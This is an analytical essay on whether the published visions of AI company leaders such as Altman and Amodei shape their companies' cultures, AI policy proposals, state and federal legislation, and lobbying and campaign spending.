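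A vision is easier to promote when it is attached to something people already fear. IBM and Cisco promoted "smart cities", full of sensors and data, with a story about an urban crisis that technology would solve. Governments do this too. Harvard STS Program's *Resources*, a collection of example texts, notes that official visions of science regularly come with warnings about stagnation or falling behind other countries. In May 1961, when the Soviet Union was ahead in space, John F. Kennedy proposed a Moon landing by the end of the decade. That goal was unusually easy to check, and American astronauts met it in July 1969.

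#### Cecil Rhodes

Cecil Rhodes provides one of the clearest and ugliest cases of a private vision that prevailed. He founded the diamond company De Beers in 1888 and was prime minister of the Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa, from 1890 to 1896. In a chapter of *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, William Kelleher Storey traces how Rhodes's personal vision, built on mining, agriculture and architecture that kept people physically apart, grew into a racist political programme and then into "a full-blown collective imaginary". Rhodes died in 1902, but his vision provided the infrastructure of the racist state in the twentieth century.

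The case exposes a problem with Jasanoff's definition, which lets a future count as "desirable" even if only the people who hold the vision want it, and as "collectively held" even if the people who will have to live in it don't share the vision. Rhodes never had to persuade the Black majority. He led a government as well as a company, so he could enact laws that most business leaders can only ask for.

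#### Futurama

General Motors had to rely on persuasion. Its Futurama exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair carried visitors in moving chairs above an enormous model of America in 1960, where motorways crossed the landscape and radio control kept cars a safe distance apart. The public was willing to pay for the motorways and engineers already knew how to build them, and in 1956 Congress authorised an interstate highway network of about 41,000 miles. The self-driving cars did not arrive by 1960, or for decades afterwards.

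#### Carbon removal in Sweden

A vision can also stall despite powerful supporters, instead of spreading steadily from the laboratory to government and then to the public. Wim Carton and Kirstine Lund Christiansen studied Swedish plans for negative emissions, the removal and storage of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Technical experts and some policymakers backed the plans. By 2021, according to Hendriks and colleagues, the technology and the policy had each become fairly stable, but the vision had not caught on with the wider public or become embedded in institutions.

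Even successful visions change when other countries adopt them. After the Second World War, Austrians reworked the nuclear visions of other countries to suit a peaceful, neutral nation. Three governments set out to copy the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's approach to innovation, with different results. Britain concentrated its version on Cambridge University, Portugal built a nationwide network to catch up with richer countries, and Singapore used the model to form global alliances and overcome its small size.

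### Do these cases prove anything?

Visions behind successful technologies are easy to find. Storey knew what became of Rhodes's plans, and Jasanoff and Kim knew that both countries they studied had built reactors. A fairer test would list the visions that existed at some date, including those since forgotten, and count how many came true. Without that count, nobody can use these cases to estimate the chance that a vision like Amodei's will prevail.

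Most of the research is too recent to answer this question. Hendriks and colleagues reviewed 306 articles on imaginaries and found fewer than ten about historical ones. Most of the rest dealt with the 2000s and 2010s and were written before the outcome was clear. Judgments about these visions can also become outdated quickly. Sweden's vision of carbon capture looked stalled in 2021, but it may just have been slow, since Stockholm's energy company decided in 2025 to build a large plant to capture and store carbon dioxide, with state support.

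The field's defenders can fairly reply that they also study failures. The sociology of expectations covers many disappointments, and some scholars now want more research on how imaginaries die out. But none of this shows how likely a vision is to succeed.

Another objection is that the concept has stretched to cover almost anything. The 306 articles appeared in 150 journals, and 105 of those journals published only one of them. The topics include nuclear power, cattle breeding, blockchain and the freezing of ovarian tissue. In *The voyages of concepts*, Carrigan (2021) is troubled that it is unclear what makes something a single imaginary and what it means to possess one. The philosopher Charles Taylor used "social imaginary" for assumptions so deep that they limit what anyone in a society can imagine. Paskins, in the BSLS review, finds little to indicate whether Jasanoff and Kim mean something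 that deep or just a popular idea.

The Harvard STS Program replies that good concepts are elastic. "Democracy" is still a useful word, though it meant different things in ancient Athens and in America in 1920, when women gained the vote. The program also sets boundaries, the main one being that a single person's vision is not an imaginary until others take it up and act on it. An essay therefore can't be called an imaginary on the day it appears. But the program doesn't specify how many people must take up the vision, or which ones. If a few hundred investors and officials act on a vision that most voters have never heard of, scholars could reasonably disagree about whether to call it an imaginary.

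It is hard to show that a vision caused an outcome. South Korea in the 1970s was much poorer than the United States, and its government was far less tolerant of protest. Either fact, rather than a national vision of nuclear power, might explain its low liability limits and quieter anti-nuclear movement. Futurama's influence is also uncertain. Three days before the fair opened, President Roosevelt sent Congress a report from the federal Bureau of Public Roads proposing a national network of free highways. General Motors may have made the idea popular, but Congress might have funded the roads anyway.

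Jasanoff argues that visions shape institutions and institutions shape what people are able to envision, so it is a mistake to look for one-way causation. She calls this process *co-production*. Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers* accordingly recommends interpretive methods, which examine what actions and institutions mean to the people involved. Co-production probably describes how nuclear power developed more accurately than any story in which a speech leads to a reactor. It is also much harder to refute, because almost any sequence of events would fit it.

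Barkett addresses a sharper version of this objection in the case of AI, that chief executives write about the future of humanity to support their companies' valuations and keep regulators friendly. This would explain the essays without any theory of imaginaries. Barkett accepts this explanation but considers it incomplete. According to Barkett, an executive who writes such an essay also helps to create the role of authorised steward of humanity's technological future, and the company's interests then partly depend on that role. If the essays were only public relations, disclosure rules might be enough to deal with them, but authority that the essays help to create would be harder to limit.

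This argument depends on readers actually granting the authority. Paskins makes a similar complaint about the 2015 book as a whole, which he finds "strikingly uninterested" in how visions reach people through media such as newspapers, films and songs. For example, the Rwandan children's sketch appears in the book, but nobody discusses what was in it.

It is possible to find evidence of that kind. To test whether a vision changed a law, a researcher could compare drafts of the law from before and after the vision appeared, ask the drafters what they had read, and check whether a similar law passed somewhere the vision never reached.

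## How do the essays persuade, and whom?

Evidence about readers is scarce, but anyone can examine the essays themselves. In *The Compulsory Imaginary* (February 2026), Barkett compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age* with Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* using critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading used to study how a text's wording makes a particular distribution of power seem natural.

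The two essays came out within weeks of each other in 2024. Altman's is short and confident, while Amodei's is long and full of hedges. Barkett nevertheless finds the same four rhetorical moves in both, and infers that they come at least partly from the two companies' position, regardless of their leaders' personalities.

### Four moves

Barkett calls the opening move *self-exemption*, in which an author disowns prophecy and then prophesies. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei says he is "often turned off" by people who talk about the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the end of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan. The quotation is accurate and the contrast is real, but Altman fits the pattern poorly. Barkett's evidence is a sentence in *The Intelligence Age* (2024) where Altman admits that AI "will not be an entirely positive story", which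 concedes risk but doesn't disown prophecy. Altman comes closest to modesty about prediction when he says the future will be too bright for anyone writing today to "do it justice".

*Teleological naturalization* means presenting AI's arrival as the next stage of history. Altman credits technology with taking humanity out of the Stone Age, first into farming and later into industry, and writes of a path that leads on to the Intelligence Age. Barkett points out that a path implies a destination that already exists, so readers may forget that particular companies and investors are choosing to build this technology. Barkett also thinks Altman's phrase "deep learning worked" hides those choices, as if it had worked "the way gravity works". But Altman adds in the next line that "we dedicated increasing resources to it", which was a choice, even if he is vague about who "we" are. Amodei writes that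 the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)", but he regards the risks themselves as "not predetermined".

In *qualified acknowledgment*, an author concedes a risk but doesn't let it change the conclusion. Altman calls the challenges "extremely high-stakes" but says "the upside is so tremendous that we owe it to ourselves" to find a way through. He doesn't consider whether the stakes might be a reason to wait. Barkett wrongly calls this Altman's only concession. Altman later discusses downsides again and expects AI to disrupt labour markets. That passage fits the pattern too, because he says he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do".

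The case against Amodei is weaker here. Barkett argues that Amodei's five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as slow experiments and missing data, mainly make his optimism look carefully calculated. Barkett has a point about the numbers. Amodei guesses that discoveries could come ten times as fast, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, which is 100 to 200 times the usual speed, and he didn't derive that range from a model. But Amodei also uses the limits to reject the idea that AI would transform the world within days, so they do change his conclusion.

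The last move, *implicit indispensability*, makes a company seem necessary without presenting it as a business. Altman never mentions OpenAI. His "we" is at first all of humanity, which learned to "melt sand" and make computer chips, but when he later writes that "we will solve the remaining problems", it must mean a much smaller group.

Amodei names Anthropic twice in his opening paragraphs alone, though Barkett counts only two mentions in the whole essay, one at the start and one much later. Barkett also claims that neither author mentions the commercial dynamics of AI, but Amodei writes that "powerful market forces" drive its development. This partly undermines the idea that Anthropic is indispensable, because markets would bring many of AI's benefits without the company. But market forces are also Amodei's reason for concentrating on the risks, where he thinks people's actions can make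 a large difference, and Anthropic presents itself as working on those risks.

### What could count against the argument?

Barkett acknowledges having no evidence of how readers responded, which limits the study to how the essays try to persuade.

A more serious problem is that Barkett treats a caveat as support for the theory. Barkett considers an author who makes huge predictions without a disclaimer to be prophesying, and says that adding a disclaimer doesn't escape the logic of the genre but "confirms it". Barkett recognizes this problem and proposes a test to separate self-exemption from ordinary hedging. Under the test, a real hedge narrows the claims that follow, introduces genuine alternatives, or still holds by the end of the essay.

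This is a good test, but Barkett applies it by asserting that Amodei would have been no less cautious without his preface, and there is no version without the preface to compare. The test gives a mixed result on the essay as written. Amodei's general warnings about grandiosity do little to restrain his predictions about health. On politics, he seriously considers a real alternative, that AI might help autocrats. Barkett thinks Amodei cancels this concession with the phrase "eternal 1991", meaning a lasting victory for liberal democracy, but Amodei makes that victory depend on a difficult strategy that could fail.

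An essay would be evidence against Barkett's argument if a risk the author admits changed a date, a number or a recommendation, or if the author openly presented the company as a seller. Suleyman's essay meets the first condition, since he argues that Microsoft should accept less capable systems because superintelligence is hard to contain. Zuckerberg's meets the second, since he lists what Meta is building and how it would price extra computing power.

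Barkett can exclude both because the claim covers only companies that put safety first, address policymakers, work at the technical frontier and say that civilisation is at stake. Barkett says only OpenAI and Anthropic fit that description. The narrow scope protects the claim from counterexamples, but it also means that the two essays the theory came from are its only test.

The writers may also sound alike because they learned to think about AI in the same place. Amodei and most of the people who founded Anthropic with him used to work at OpenAI. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may explain part of the similarity, but doesn't think they explain all of it, because the two companies have different cultures and good reasons to sound different.

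### The four moves in *The Adolescence of Technology*

Amodei's January 2026 essay on risk provides a small test, since Barkett's study doesn't include it.

Examples of writers breaking their own rules are easy to find. Amodei rejects "quasi-religious" thinking about AI and writes that "nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood". A few paragraphs later he argues that, if the present trend continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI beats people at essentially everything. He also writes that "humanity needs to wake up".

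The appeal to history is even clearer than in 2024. The title compares the arrival of powerful AI to adolescence, which nobody can skip, and Amodei calls this rite of passage "inevitable". As before, he means that AI's arrival is inevitable, not its outcome. He thinks the belief in inevitable doom is both false and self-fulfilling.

The description "qualified acknowledgment" mostly doesn't fit the essay. Risk is its subject and changes what Amodei recommends, including some laws that would bind every company. He is still confident, writing that "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully, and a defender of Barkett could call that the old pattern at greater length. But his conclusions had changed a lot by September 2026, when he was asking companies to slow their most advanced research.

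Whether he makes Anthropic seem indispensable depends on what counts as doing so. He breaks the rule about not naming the firm when he describes what he has seen "from within Anthropic" and how AI now writes much of its code. But he presents the company as a place where people learn the truth about AI, not as a business with customers. He also thinks "people who don't build AI systems every day are wildly miscalibrated" about how reliable neat theories of AI behaviour are. That may be true, but it gives AI developers special authority over a question that affects everyone.

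So two of the moves carry over well, one mostly doesn't, and one needs a looser definition. This reasonably supports the idea of a recurring style, but only weakly supports Barkett's stronger claim that the companies' position compels their leaders to write this way.

### Signals to investors, customers and regulators

A reader with a business background might prefer a simpler explanation, that the essays are signals to people whose help the companies need. On this view, the essays reassure investors by describing progress as inevitable and regulators by talking about helping humanity.

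There is some evidence that the essays are aimed partly at investors, customers and policymakers. When *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared, Sherwood News reported that Anthropic was valued at about $15 billion and was seeking to roughly double that in a new funding round. Fortune (2026) describes *The Adolescence of Technology* as partly "a novella-length marketing message", because many of Anthropic's safety measures also make its models more reliable and easier to control, which businesses want. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei (2026) recalled that while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer technology, it had been hard to convince most policymakers that it needed anything but a hands-off approach.

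The timing proves little by itself, because AI companies raise money so often that an essay can easily coincide with a funding round. Economists also usually expect a signal to require a sacrifice that would make an insincere person hesitate to send it, and writing an essay requires little sacrifice. An investor who wanted to know whether Amodei meant what he wrote would learn more from what he gave up.

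Barkett replies that the essays also help create the authority their authors already seem to have. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has such authority and is unusually candid about it. In an October 2026 lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, he told economists, bankers and policymakers to expect rapid change. In his newsletter, *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) describes himself as both "a narrator of what is happening in AI" and one of the people behind it, and says he wants to be clear about his culpability.

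That is close to the role Barkett describes. But the IMF might have invited a founder of one of the world's most valuable AI companies regardless of what its leaders had written. To find out how much the essays contribute, a researcher could compare how often public bodies consult AI executives who publish visions with how often they consult executives of similar companies who don't.

### Do the authors believe it?

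A third possibility is that the authors mean what they write. Amodei says he offers his predictions "earnestly and sincerely", but an insincere author could write the same words, so what he did in private is better evidence of his sincerity.

In an internal memo in 2022, two years before *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei put the chance that AGI would lead to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity" at 20 to 30 percent. The memo became public through court records, according to the Washington Post's November 2026 report on Anthropic, which Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes at length. The memo could have served to motivate his colleagues, but it is hard to explain as a message to investors or regulators.

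Amodei has also turned down favourable publicity. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, describes a private meeting with investors and advisers early in 2026. A director suggested a campaign about AI's promise in areas like drug discovery, to improve the public's poor opinion of AI. Amodei refused immediately because he thought the stakes were existential. During the World Cup, Anthropic instead ran a television advertisement that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones. Amodei warns against prophets, but an investor complained that he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

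This counts against the idea that Altman simply tells investors what they want to hear. It doesn't rule out a subtler commercial motive, since a company can stand out by being the one that admits the danger. None of this evidence shows what he believes.

An executive's essay can also be both sincere and self-interested. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to start AI companies, and investors who share that expectation are more likely to fund them, so an executive can help the business by writing exactly what he thinks. If he is wrong, he has little reason to notice while the company is succeeding.

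### Who is persuaded?

Arena Magazine complained that most writers on AI risk mention the benefits only vaguely, and ranked *Machines of Loving Grace* "among the most sophisticated and concrete treatments yet". Axios was less impressed by Altman's shorter essay, contrasting his bright future with AI systems that still made things up and cost a great deal to run. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz thought *The Adolescence of Technology* would work best on someone who knows the basics, hasn't thought about them much, and "is willing to listen given the source". If he is right, some of the persuasion comes from Amodei's job rather than his arguments. These reviewers all write about technology, though, and may not resemble other readers.

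The best evidence of influence comes from inside Anthropic. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the company, including current and former employees. They said chief executive Dario Amodei leads through essays, long memos on Slack, and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". According to the extracts on Slashdot, his writing and talks have made several beliefs seem obvious within the company, including that AI will inevitably supersede humans and that the United States must limit China's AI development. *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* reports that he spends up to 40% of his time on the culture of the 3,500-employee company.

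These beliefs have practical consequences. A former employee told the Post that colleagues saw themselves as the responsible ones and reasoned that "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power". Barkett looked for a sense of indispensability in the wording of the essays, and the former employee describes the same attitude as widespread among colleagues.

OpenAI has made its chief executive's language official in a different way. Altman titled a post on his personal website "The Intelligence Age", and since August 2026 *Intelligence Age* has been a regular series in OpenAI's newsroom. The company has adopted the phrase, but this isn't evidence that its employees believe in it.

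Even at Anthropic, it is hard to tell whether Amodei's essays persuade employees or the company hires people who already agree with him. The company screened recruits, including applicants for back-office jobs, with a "culture interview" that a hiring manager described in a text message as "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". 星島日報's *Anthropic爆驚人內幕 「企業文化如邪教」* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the Post's report, says that Amodei's ideas were an important consideration in these interviews.

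The screening may not work well either. In August, *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Amodei worried that new employees had not come for the mission. His essays are free online, so an applicant who mainly wants the salary can study them before the interview.

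## Have the visions shaped laws and policies?

An essay can change how a company's own staff think, but only legislators and officials can turn it into law. That takes several steps, and at each one the vision may influence the outcome, or it may just be present while something else determines it.

| Step | What would show that a vision mattered | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the problem | Officials adopt a term or worry that first appeared in the vision | The technology itself alarmed them |
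| Narrowing the options | Officials drop an option and give the vision's reasons | The option was unpopular or expensive |
| Publishing a proposal | A bill copies distinctive wording or numbers | Both texts copied an earlier law |
| Lobbying and campaign money | Successive drafts show a change the company asked for | Other groups asked for it too |
| Adoption | The drafters of a law credit the company | The law would have passed anyway |

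### Naming the problem and narrowing the options

Academic research has concentrated on the early steps. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022), whose study Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise, compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive, and concluded that this uncertain future required leadership and policy intervention. But each fitted AI to its own politics, culture and economy. The same study found the lock-in effect in national AI strategies.

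The language is close to what Barkett found in Altman and Amodei. But the study appeared two years before *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace*, so these governments can't have taken the language from either essay. The idea is much older than the companies. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would improve themselves.

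Bakiner (2023) studied a later stage, analysing 302 papers that interested groups submitted in response to the draft of the EU's AI Act. The respondents disagreed about what AI is, whether law can or should steer technology, and how far lawmakers should intervene in scientific disputes. They also disagreed with the lawmakers about how to oversee AI. This counts against the idea that one company's vision had taken over the debate, but it doesn't show whose submission changed the text. Finding that out would require matching each submission to later amendments and accounting for private meetings.

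Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that stories about AI narrow the range of policies officials consider possible. They read one text from each of three camps: people who fear extinction, people who want to speed AI up, and critics who focus on present harms. Each text makes some responses look pointless. In his manifesto, for example, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen presents regulators as an obstacle to progress. But three texts can't show what officials did after reading them, and Oldenburg and Papyshev claim only that such stories could influence policy.

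OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law on the most advanced models, published on 2 June 2026, contains a more direct example of narrowing. Khan (2026), in a clause-by-clause commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, considers the definition of safety the blueprint's most consequential choice. The definition includes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and AI that speeds up its own development, but leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Khan finds the choice defensible, because those are the risks that could be catastrophic, but also convenient, because it shifts the burden from the companies to the government.

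OpenAI didn't invent this narrow definition, though. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine regulatory frameworks by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that American state bills on advanced models already focused on catastrophes. EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

### OpenAI's industrial policy

OpenAI's broadest attempt to set the agenda came two months earlier, when its global affairs team wrote *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The Decoder highlighted its proposals for a public wealth fund, trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay, and higher capital gains taxes for top earners. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) also reports proposals to expand the electricity grid faster and create a safety net that responds quickly to upheaval. OpenAI also wants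 access to AI to be as basic as access to electricity.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page introducing the paper, calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". To keep the discussion going, OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000, up to $1 million in credits for its models, and events at a new workshop in Washington. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and stopped accepting new ones. The number of responses shows interest, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't break down who wrote them or what they wanted. Bakiner could study the European responses because the European Commission publishes them.

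The critics disagreed about what was wrong with the paper. From the left, Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, described it as marketing presented as policy. His best evidence is OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and set up a public computing cluster. OpenAI's paper recommends several similar measures, but the company lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which he did. Salvaggio acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected only to the bill's details or to a state making such rules.

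Writing from the libertarian right in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, Nicastro (2026) praised the proposed benefits that workers would keep when they change jobs and the proposed help for people starting businesses. He argued that the proposed taxes would discourage investment, and doubted that governments could manage a wealth fund, since state and local pension plans are $1.48 trillion in debt.

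Policy specialists mostly worried about how anyone would carry out the ideas. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a "New Deal"*, quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who coined the "regulatory nihilism" charge. Leicht thought such large changes would take a major political effort and suggested that the industry put its money and lobbying skill behind them. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, told Goldman that she had heard all of the ideas at nine Senate forums in 2023 and 2024. If she is right, OpenAI brought more attention to ideas that were already circulating in Washington. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, found OpenAI's paper more visionary than anything politicians had produced.

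#### Did any of it reach a bill?

The wealth fund came closest to shaping law. On 18 June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders released the text of the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in shares, and the public would own half of the leading companies. The Next Web (2026) reports Sanders's estimate that the fund would hold roughly $7 trillion and have to pay out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. According to Roll Call, the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

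Altman had proposed payment in shares, a distinctive detail of Sanders's plan, five years earlier. *Moore's Law for Everything* suggested that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, to a public fund. A fund that kept all those shares would own half of each company after 20 to 30 years, whereas Sanders wants to start at half.

That resemblance doesn't show that Sanders got the idea from Altman. Alaska has paid its residents dividends from an oil fund since 1982, and other politicians were considering similar ideas. In *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership*, Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report that President Trump was discussing a possible "partnership with the American public" in early June. His administration had already taken a 10% stake in Intel.

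They also report that Altman asked to meet Sanders after the senator announced his plan. Altman told him that he too wanted the public to own shares in AI companies, but couldn't support 50%. A month later, Altman proposed giving 5% of OpenAI's equity to a national fund, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026). In this sequence, Altman responds to Sanders and makes a specific offer only after Sanders demands ten times as much.

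The two funds would also work differently. OpenAI's would invest in a range of companies and could pay the returns to citizens. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission would use the public's voting shares to block company decisions that hurt Americans, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. OpenAI's paper therefore shares the bill's idea of public ownership, but not its main means of control.

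The four-day week also reached Congress before OpenAI proposed its trials. Sanders introduced a bill for a 32-hour week in March 2024, two years earlier.

### A standing office for visions

In August 2026, OpenAI's new Strategic Futures team launched its blog. The first post, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), says the team wants to work out how a free society should change so that people keep their rights and agency as AI transforms it. Ball argues that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and taxpayers. If machines can fight and administer, and data centres can supply the revenue, rulers may no longer need a bargain with the public, and people could lose power even if they kept voting.

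Ball concludes from this that individual autonomy is worth some loss of security and economic growth. A small category of risks does require collective action, in Ball's view, but that action should be "as narrow and modest as possible". Ball also argues that acts by AI systems that could injure bystanders or damage their property should be traceable to a responsible person or organisation, but that people should be free to use AI anonymously in many settings.

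A preference for narrow collective action would suit OpenAI, although Ball also writes that no company or oligopoly should control the economy. He notes that the posts express personal views, not OpenAI's positions. This lets staff think freely, but it also lets the company test reactions to an idea without committing to it. OpenAI's formal proposals, such as the June blueprint, are a better basis for holding it to a position. The blog has been running for only a few months, so it is too early to expect it to have visibly influenced legislation.

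### From disclosure to the power to block

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) changed what Anthropic was asking governments to do. Amodei explains the company's earlier position partly with the Collingridge dilemma: people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, he thought AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, but it was unclear what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A strict law might therefore have created pointless work and missed the real risk.

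Anthropic therefore supported laws that require companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. Disclosure was meant to produce evidence that legislators could use to write more precise laws. Amodei says the company helped pass three disclosure laws: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois.

He now thinks disclosure is not enough. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model skilled at finding security flaws. He writes that this skill showed that AI models are tools of "global and national strategic consequence". He wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. Under such rules, a government could block or reverse the release of a dangerous model.

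Anthropic (2026) gave the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, released with the essay. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for dangers involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other dangers worse, and engage an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. A government agency could seek fines, stop a company from releasing more models until it corrected a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

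In the essay, Amodei writes that governments should block unsafe models, whereas the framework offers "a range of options" and suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. One of its optional safeguards would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. The agency could act only after one of four violations, such as a missing report or a finding by the developer or evaluator that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

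Amodei's essay appeared about a week after OpenAI's blueprint and President Trump's executive order on advanced AI. The three documents differ most on whether anyone can stop the release of an AI model.

| | Testing before release | Power to stop a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Voluntary | None | A separate 2025 order set up a task force to challenge them |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Compulsory, by a federal centre | None; a company may release if the test runs late | Federal law would replace those on the same risks |
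| Anthropic's framework | Compulsory, with outside evaluators | Yes, after certain violations | They stay unless federal law is at least as strong |

The order came before the essay, so the essay can't have caused it. Anthropic's model Mythos is a more likely cause. CSIS reports that its restricted release in April prompted the White House to consider government review of models before release, for the first time under this administration. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of models "released in the wild after they've been proven safe", but the final order was voluntary. Anthropic's documented influence on federal policy therefore came from what its model could do. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

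Two days after the essay, the government used export controls to block access to Anthropic's Mythos and newer Fable models for people who were not American citizens. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing the release of advanced models "based on unspecified criteria". This differs from what Amodei proposed. If ARI is right, the administration took the power to block models without the limits in his company's framework, which would give the agency a published list of violations and suggests equal treatment of developers and fast review by the courts.

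Anthropic's economic proposals have received less attention. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that the proposed measures expand as unemployment rises. At around 5%, the government would open an investment account for every child at birth and insure workers against falling wages. At around 10%, it would expand unemployment benefits. If unemployment passed its historic highs, Anthropic would consider a basic income, a wealth fund or higher capital gains taxes.

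OpenAI's April paper also includes two of these last measures, as preparation for superintelligence, but Anthropic would reserve them for an emergency. It is unclear how severe the emergency would have to be. For comparison, American unemployment reached almost 15% in 2020 and about 25% in the Great Depression.

### Who changed the state laws?

The state laws are a better test of influence than the federal proposals because they passed and CSIS has compared their drafts. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement. California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. New York's RAISE Act started with a similar requirement, which was dropped after fierce opposition.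 CSIS concludes that the strictest bills failed and that more modest ones, which matched what companies already did, became law.

When Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53, it wrote that much of the plan reflected "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". Companies clearly influenced these laws, but through their existing practices and objections. People can prefer a law that most companies already obey without believing in a compressed century of medical progress.

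The states did not simply copy the companies, though. In 2025, Anthropic published a transparency framework intended to inform legislators. CSIS was surprised that it lacked measures to protect models from theft, because all the other frameworks in the comparison had them. Anthropic's 2026 framework has a section on security, so the company may have learned from the legislators on this point.

CSIS attributes the similarities to "coevolution", in which many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups worked on several sets of rules at once. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI. Matching wording is therefore poor evidence of influence. Roll Call reports that the Great American AI Act, a federal bill, defines catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" of serious harm and applies to developers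 with more than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's framework uses the same phrase and figure, but two members of Congress released a draft of the bill about a week before the framework, and Anthropic says its definition follows SB 53.

Even the veto of SB 1047 has more than one possible cause. OpenAI lobbied for it, but so did others in the industry. Newsom's stated reason was that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

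### What the companies pay for

A company that wants a policy should be willing to spend money on it, so spending is a useful check on published visions. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, both company records. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) put their combined spending in the second quarter at $3.17 million.

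They still spend less on lobbying than the established technology companies. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone* in the same quarter.

These totals don't show what a company asked for. Federal disclosures list the bills and subjects lobbyists worked on, but companies don't have to state which side they took. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, says the AI companies were trying to limit regulation and shape the rules on data centres and advanced models. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that some companies favour more oversight.

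Campaign donations are larger than lobbying spending, and it is easier to see which policies they support. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, New York Post, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political committee. That is more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent on federal lobbying from the start of 2024 to September 2026, which POGO puts at about $37 million. An opposing committee, Leading the Future, wants rules friendly to the industry. Goldman reported in April that its biggest donor was Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

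The two sides opposed each other in a Democratic congressional primary in New York before November's midterm elections. Alex Bores, the main author of the RAISE Act, ran and lost. Groups linked to Anthropic put $10 million into supporting him, including $3 million from Public First Action, while Leading the Future attacked him.

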